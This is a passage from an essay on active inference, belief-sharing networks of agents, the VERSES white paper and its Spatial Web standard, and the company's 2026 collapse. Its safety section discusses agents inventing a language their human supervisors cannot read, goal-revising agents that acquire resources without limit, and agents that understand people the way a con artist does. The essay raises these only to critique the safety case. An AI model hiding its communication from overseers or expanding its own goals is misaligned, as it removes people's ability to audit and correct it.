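The contrast between federated inference and collective predictive coding matters most because Taniguchi also links his hypothesis to Friston's free energy principle, although his naming game uses random sampling instead of variational inference. In *From joint attention to shared symbols*, two agents viewed ten scanned objects from different angles. Each had trained its own image network, and they had no hidden states in common. Agents that were selective about which words they accepted agreed on names more often and sorted the objects better than agents that accepted every word or didn't communicate. A common vocabulary therefore doesn't require the common world model that federated inference starts from.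 However, the researchers supplied the common object and the number of available words, and they tested the agents only on views from training.

These simulations mostly deal with naming things. The sentinels, for instance, have no word to say that the subject is circling them. *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2026) goes further by including verbs. It combines active inference with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train a simulated robot to obey commands such as "push left red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five objects make 180 possible commands. After training on 60 of them, the robot carried out the other 120 with 85% success. With a smaller vocabulary that allowed 48 commands, the robot again trained on a third of them, but carried out the rest with only 29% success.

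Curiosity made the learning faster. A version of the robot without curiosity reached 41% at the same stage, and 81% with twice the training.

This robot can handle combinations of words that the sentinels can't, but the language it learns was written by people. A tutor gives the commands and names whatever the robot has just done, and the robot can't ask questions or invent words. Tinker and colleagues suggest, as future work on "federated active inference", having several robots develop verbs among themselves.

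## From belief sharing to the Spatial Web

VERSES wanted cars, robots, sensors and people to share beliefs over a network as large as the web. In the white paper, Friston and colleagues argue that such a network is the likeliest route to superintelligence, and that the first step towards it is a common technical standard. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence in nature is collective and nested. Intelligent things tend to consist of smaller things that are also intelligent to some degree, so AI should grow by connecting agents instead of just adding data and parameters to one system.
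2. Agents can pool their beliefs only if they share at least part of a generative model.
3. Their messages have to contain probabilities, identify the hidden state those probabilities concern, and declare their origin.
4. Declaring an origin calls for spatial addresses, much as groups of neurons receive input from particular places in the brain.
5. AI therefore needs a modelling language and a message protocol with spatial addresses built in. A working group at IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, was already developing these as the Spatial Web standard.

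### Fish, elephants and addresses

The white paper gives examples from nature, such as a school of fish that can sense how light changes across a wide area, although each fish detects only the light around it. The fish respond to how their neighbours move rather than exchanging probabilities, and Friston's 2023 paper warned that this indirect kind of sharing can amplify noise. The examples show that groups can do things their members can't, which is some reason to build networks of agents. They don't show that a network will do better than a single large system, since engineers, unlike evolution, don't have to start from cells.

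To explain why agents need a common model, Friston and colleagues imagine someone in a locked, dark room who feels a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant. Six people spread around the room would work this out sooner by telling each other what they feel. But because they don't share a brain, each has to know what the others mean by "trunk" and distinguish what is in the room from where each person is standing.

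This is a good argument for common concepts, but it doesn't quite illustrate belief sharing, because the six people report what they feel, not how likely they think it is that they're touching an elephant. If they reported their conclusions instead, they could end up in an echo chamber. The white paper mentions echo chambers only in a footnote, as something that can happen when agents prefer certain partners.

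Friston and colleagues represent the network as a factor graph, a diagram with a node for each part of a model and a line wherever two parts exchange messages. Each agent is a cluster of nodes that thinks by passing messages within the cluster and communicates by exchanging messages with other clusters. In principle, any agent could then learn about everything the others observe.

An agent on such a network would have to choose which messages to attend to. Friston and colleagues call this "a solved problem" in principle, at least in the simple case, because the agent can pick the messages with the greatest expected information gain. But a message's value depends on its sender's reliability, which the agent would have to learn. The three sentinels never faced this problem because they heard every call, and all callers were honest and used the same language.

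Friston and colleagues also doubted that AIs could communicate with each other in a human language, because AI systems trained to write prompts for language models often produced meaningless strings, which suggested that the models didn't understand English as people do. A better reason for a special format is that ordinary sentences rarely state exact probabilities. But people can read ordinary sentences, which matters for a network meant to include them.

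The argument is weakest where it moves from messages that declare their origin to messages with spatial addresses. Knowing who sent a message is useful, for example to avoid counting the same report twice, but a serial number would be enough for that. Location matters when agents move around in the same physical space. A robot that reports an obstacle "on the left" also has to give its own position and heading, but two programs comparing the likely causes of a patient's fever don't need to share their locations.

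The 2023 simulations don't support this step either, because they used neither the proposed protocol nor spatial addresses. Listeners added up the calls without needing to know who had made them. The equations would stay the same if the nine locations around the birds were replaced with nine diagnoses.

The white paper's funders, VERSES and the Spatial Web Foundation, had an interest in its conclusion. The Foundation, which VERSES called its "nonprofit arm" in *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, also wrote the specification on which the standard is based. IEEE (2025) lists Gabriel René, the VERSES chief executive and a co-author of the white paper, as chair of the working group.

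### What the standard covers

The standard centres on the Hyperspace Modeling Language (HSML) and the Hyperspace Transaction Protocol (HSTP). VERSES's *Use case* calls HSML "a kind of grammar" for describing things and their relationships in space. HSTP sets out how those things exchange information securely.

A drone delivering blood to a hospital could request information about everything within 50 metres of the roof, and receive descriptions of the landing pad and a nearby crane in a vocabulary it can process. The hospital's system would check the drone's credentials before letting it use the pad. A contract that both people and machines can read could trigger payment when the blood arrives.

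IEEE's summary of the standard covers each of these functions: a format for queries about a region of space, a vocabulary for objects and activities, credentials that control access, and a contract language that machines can execute. It doesn't mention probabilities or a rule for pooling beliefs. Agents could presumably send each other beliefs over such a network, but they would still need to agree on how to combine them.

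IEEE's standards board approved the standard on 28 May 2025, and IEEE lists it as active. It is identical in content to the document the Foundation submitted. In a company announcement carried by Stockwatch, René congratulated about 300 working group participants on five years of work and said the standards marked "the dawn of the next era of the Web". The announcement compared the standards to Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

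IEEE approval is a long way from widespread use. Wi-Fi, for example, became important because manufacturers built it into their devices. The Spatial Web standard was one of 19 new standards the board approved that day (IEEE SA, 2025). In December 2025, IEEE listed no further projects for the Spatial Web working group, and in February 2026 the group's IEEE calendar showed no upcoming events.

### The roadmap

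The white paper ends with a timetable for AI based on active inference. It starts from "S0", which covers existing methods such as deep learning, and has four further stages:

| Stage | What the AI does | Theory | Proof of principle | Deployment at scale | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: Sentient | Chooses actions that should yield information and preferred outcomes | Established | Established | Provisional | 6 months |
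| S2: Sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will believe after it acts | Established | Established | Provisional | 1 year |
| S3: Sympathetic | Takes the perspective of its users and other AIs | Established | Provisional | Provisional | 2 years |
| S4: Shared | Forms a collective intelligence with people and other AIs | Established | Aspirational | Aspirational | 8 years |

"Sentient" here means responsive to the senses, and Friston and colleagues stress that it doesn't mean conscious. They equate S2 with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and S4 with superintelligence. The table therefore puts AGI one year away and lists its proof of principle as already established.

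This is plausible only because they define S2 by how an agent plans, and a small simulation can plan that way. Their introduction describes AGI as the ability to solve problems in any domain at or beyond the human level, which is far more demanding.

Their rating of S4 was more cautious. The version dated 12 January 2024 still calls S4's proof of principle "aspirational", although the three-bird simulations had come out five weeks earlier. That rating seems right, because S4 is meant to bring together agents that have already reached S3, and the sentinels in the simulations can't take each other's perspective. They add the other birds' beliefs to their own without working out what each bird can see or why it might be mistaken. The simulations also included no people.

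In a later webinar, VERSES (2026) told investors that AXIOM, its "digital brain", had beaten Google DeepMind in a test on ten video games, and that the company had adapted the technology for robots in a simulated household. These results bear on whether active inference can produce capable agents, but neither tests a network of people and machines.

### The case for safety

Friston and colleagues think their kind of AI would be easier to check than today's "black boxes", because people could read its beliefs. An agent's generative model divides the world into distinct hidden states. An auditor could look up how probable the agent thought each state was when it made a decision, and search the model for bias.

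This would work well for the sentinels, whose programmers chose every state. If an agent learned its own states, someone would first have to work out what those states represented. A language that agents develop among themselves could make auditing even harder. In 2023, Friston and his co-authors counted it as an advantage that outsiders can't understand such a language, but those outsiders would include human supervisors.

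Friston and colleagues also expect agents with shared models to understand other points of view, which should help them cooperate with people. But an agent can understand people without wishing them well, as a good con artist does. The white paper acknowledges that a network could settle into a bad equilibrium, such as one resembling the relationship between predators and prey.

Their argument about individuality is more unusual. They reject ant colonies as a model because most ants are replaceable copies of one another. Each person has different experiences and so knows something that nobody else does. Erasing these differences would lose information, so they conclude that a network must protect individuality to work at all.

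This makes people with distinctive and useful knowledge valuable to the network, but it protects everyone else less. It is also in tension with the method. Friston and colleagues expect belief sharing to limit both conformity and eccentricity, but in the 2023 simulations it pushed all the agents towards the same conclusion.

VERSES also proposed giving AI systems goals based on homeostasis, which means keeping conditions within a stable range, as a thermostat does. Many AI systems instead learn by maximising a reward, and may never reach a point where they have enough. VERSES argued that homeostatic goals are "intrinsically self-limiting" and that an agent could revise them as its model of the world changed. A thermostat stops heating once the room is warm, but a more capable agent might keep acquiring resources to make sure that nothing could ever disturb the temperature. An agent that can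 revise its goals might also revise them for the worse.

Friston and colleagues warn in the white paper that a network able to monitor itself raises questions about authority and power, and that its designers would have to guard against abuse. They also accept that biased data will produce biased AI whatever technology is used. They expect that solving these problems will require some combination of social policies, regulation and ethical norms as well as technical measures, but they don't say who should govern the network.

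### Reception

Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, took an interest in these ideas. The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, has an entry on the free energy principle that presents ecosystems of collective intelligence as both a proposed solution to alignment and another way of thinking about it. It contrasts active inference with reinforcement learning and repeats the argument that explicit beliefs are easier to interpret.

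One objection is that agents can agree on the facts and still want different things. Two poker players who showed each other their cards would have the same beliefs about who was winning, but each would still want the other's money. In a zero-sum game like this, where one player's gain is the other's loss, players also have good reason not to share what they know.

Friston and colleagues could reply that in active inference, an agent's preferences are part of its generative model, so agents that shared a whole model would share preferences too. The white paper claims that shared goals emerge from shared models. However, the sentinels shared only their beliefs about the subject, and even agents with identical models can compete. If two birds each prefer "I get the worm" and there is only one worm, they have the same preference but can't both satisfy it.

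Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, praised a different part of the company's approach. According to VERSES's newsletter, he said in a public conversation with Friston that many machine-learning researchers have "a violent aversion" to building innate structure into their models, and he gave VERSES credit for not sharing it. His praise supports giving an agent a model of the world, but it isn't evidence that connecting such agents would produce superintelligence.

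On 19 December 2023, VERSES published *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* as a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. The letter claimed a breakthrough in active inference and asked for OpenAI's help, citing a promise in OpenAI's charter to assist any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

### The end of VERSES's AI research

VERSES ran short of money long before the eight years ended. In January 2026, VERSES (2026) announced that it was restructuring its workforce to concentrate on its main markets. It cut about half its staff, according to BriefGlance's *VERSES AI Cuts Workforce in Half to Sharpen Focus on Core Markets*. On 10 February, VERSES (2026) announced that René and his co-founder Dan Mapes, another author of the white paper, had resigned for personal reasons.

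In its webinar eight days later, VERSES told investors that the Spatial Web would "take a back seat for a little while", along with robotics and supply chains. The company would concentrate on software for financial firms, starting with portfolio managers. Someone asked whether it was true that VERSES had no engineers or researchers left. James Hendrickson, the president and chief operating officer, said it wasn't, and that the company had "the right number" to meet its commitments.

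Four months later, on 18 June 2026, VERSES announced that it would end its AI research and development and look for other business opportunities. The board cited the company's limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of its products and the time it would take to earn revenue from them. David Scott, who had replaced René, said the company had tried to raise money, merge or sell assets, but couldn't close a deal.

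Hendrickson and Hari Thiruvengada, the chief technology officer, resigned over disagreements with the board, including one about the company's failure to pay some employees wages they had earned. VERSES accepted Friston's resignation in the same announcement, without giving a reason for it. It didn't say what would happen to the remaining researchers or to its work on the Spatial Web.

The next day, the Cboe Canada stock exchange suspended trading in VERSES shares and began a 90-day review of whether to delist the company. VERSES was by then worth about 3.7 million Canadian dollars, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026).

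These reasons were mostly commercial, so the closure isn't evidence that belief sharing doesn't work. But it ended the company's own attempt to carry out the roadmap. If the eight years began with the first version of the white paper, S4 was still about four and a half years away.

Others can still use the Spatial Web standard, since IEEE approved it independently of the company's products. Mapes remained involved after leaving VERSES, and LA SIGGRAPH's *Dan Mapes for 2026 Vice-Chair* describes him as the founder and director of the Spatial Web Foundation. Friston is also a co-founder of Stanhope AI, a separate London start-up that began in 2023. It had recently raised money to expand its field trials in 2026, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Funding supports development of adaptive artificial intelligence for the physical world*.
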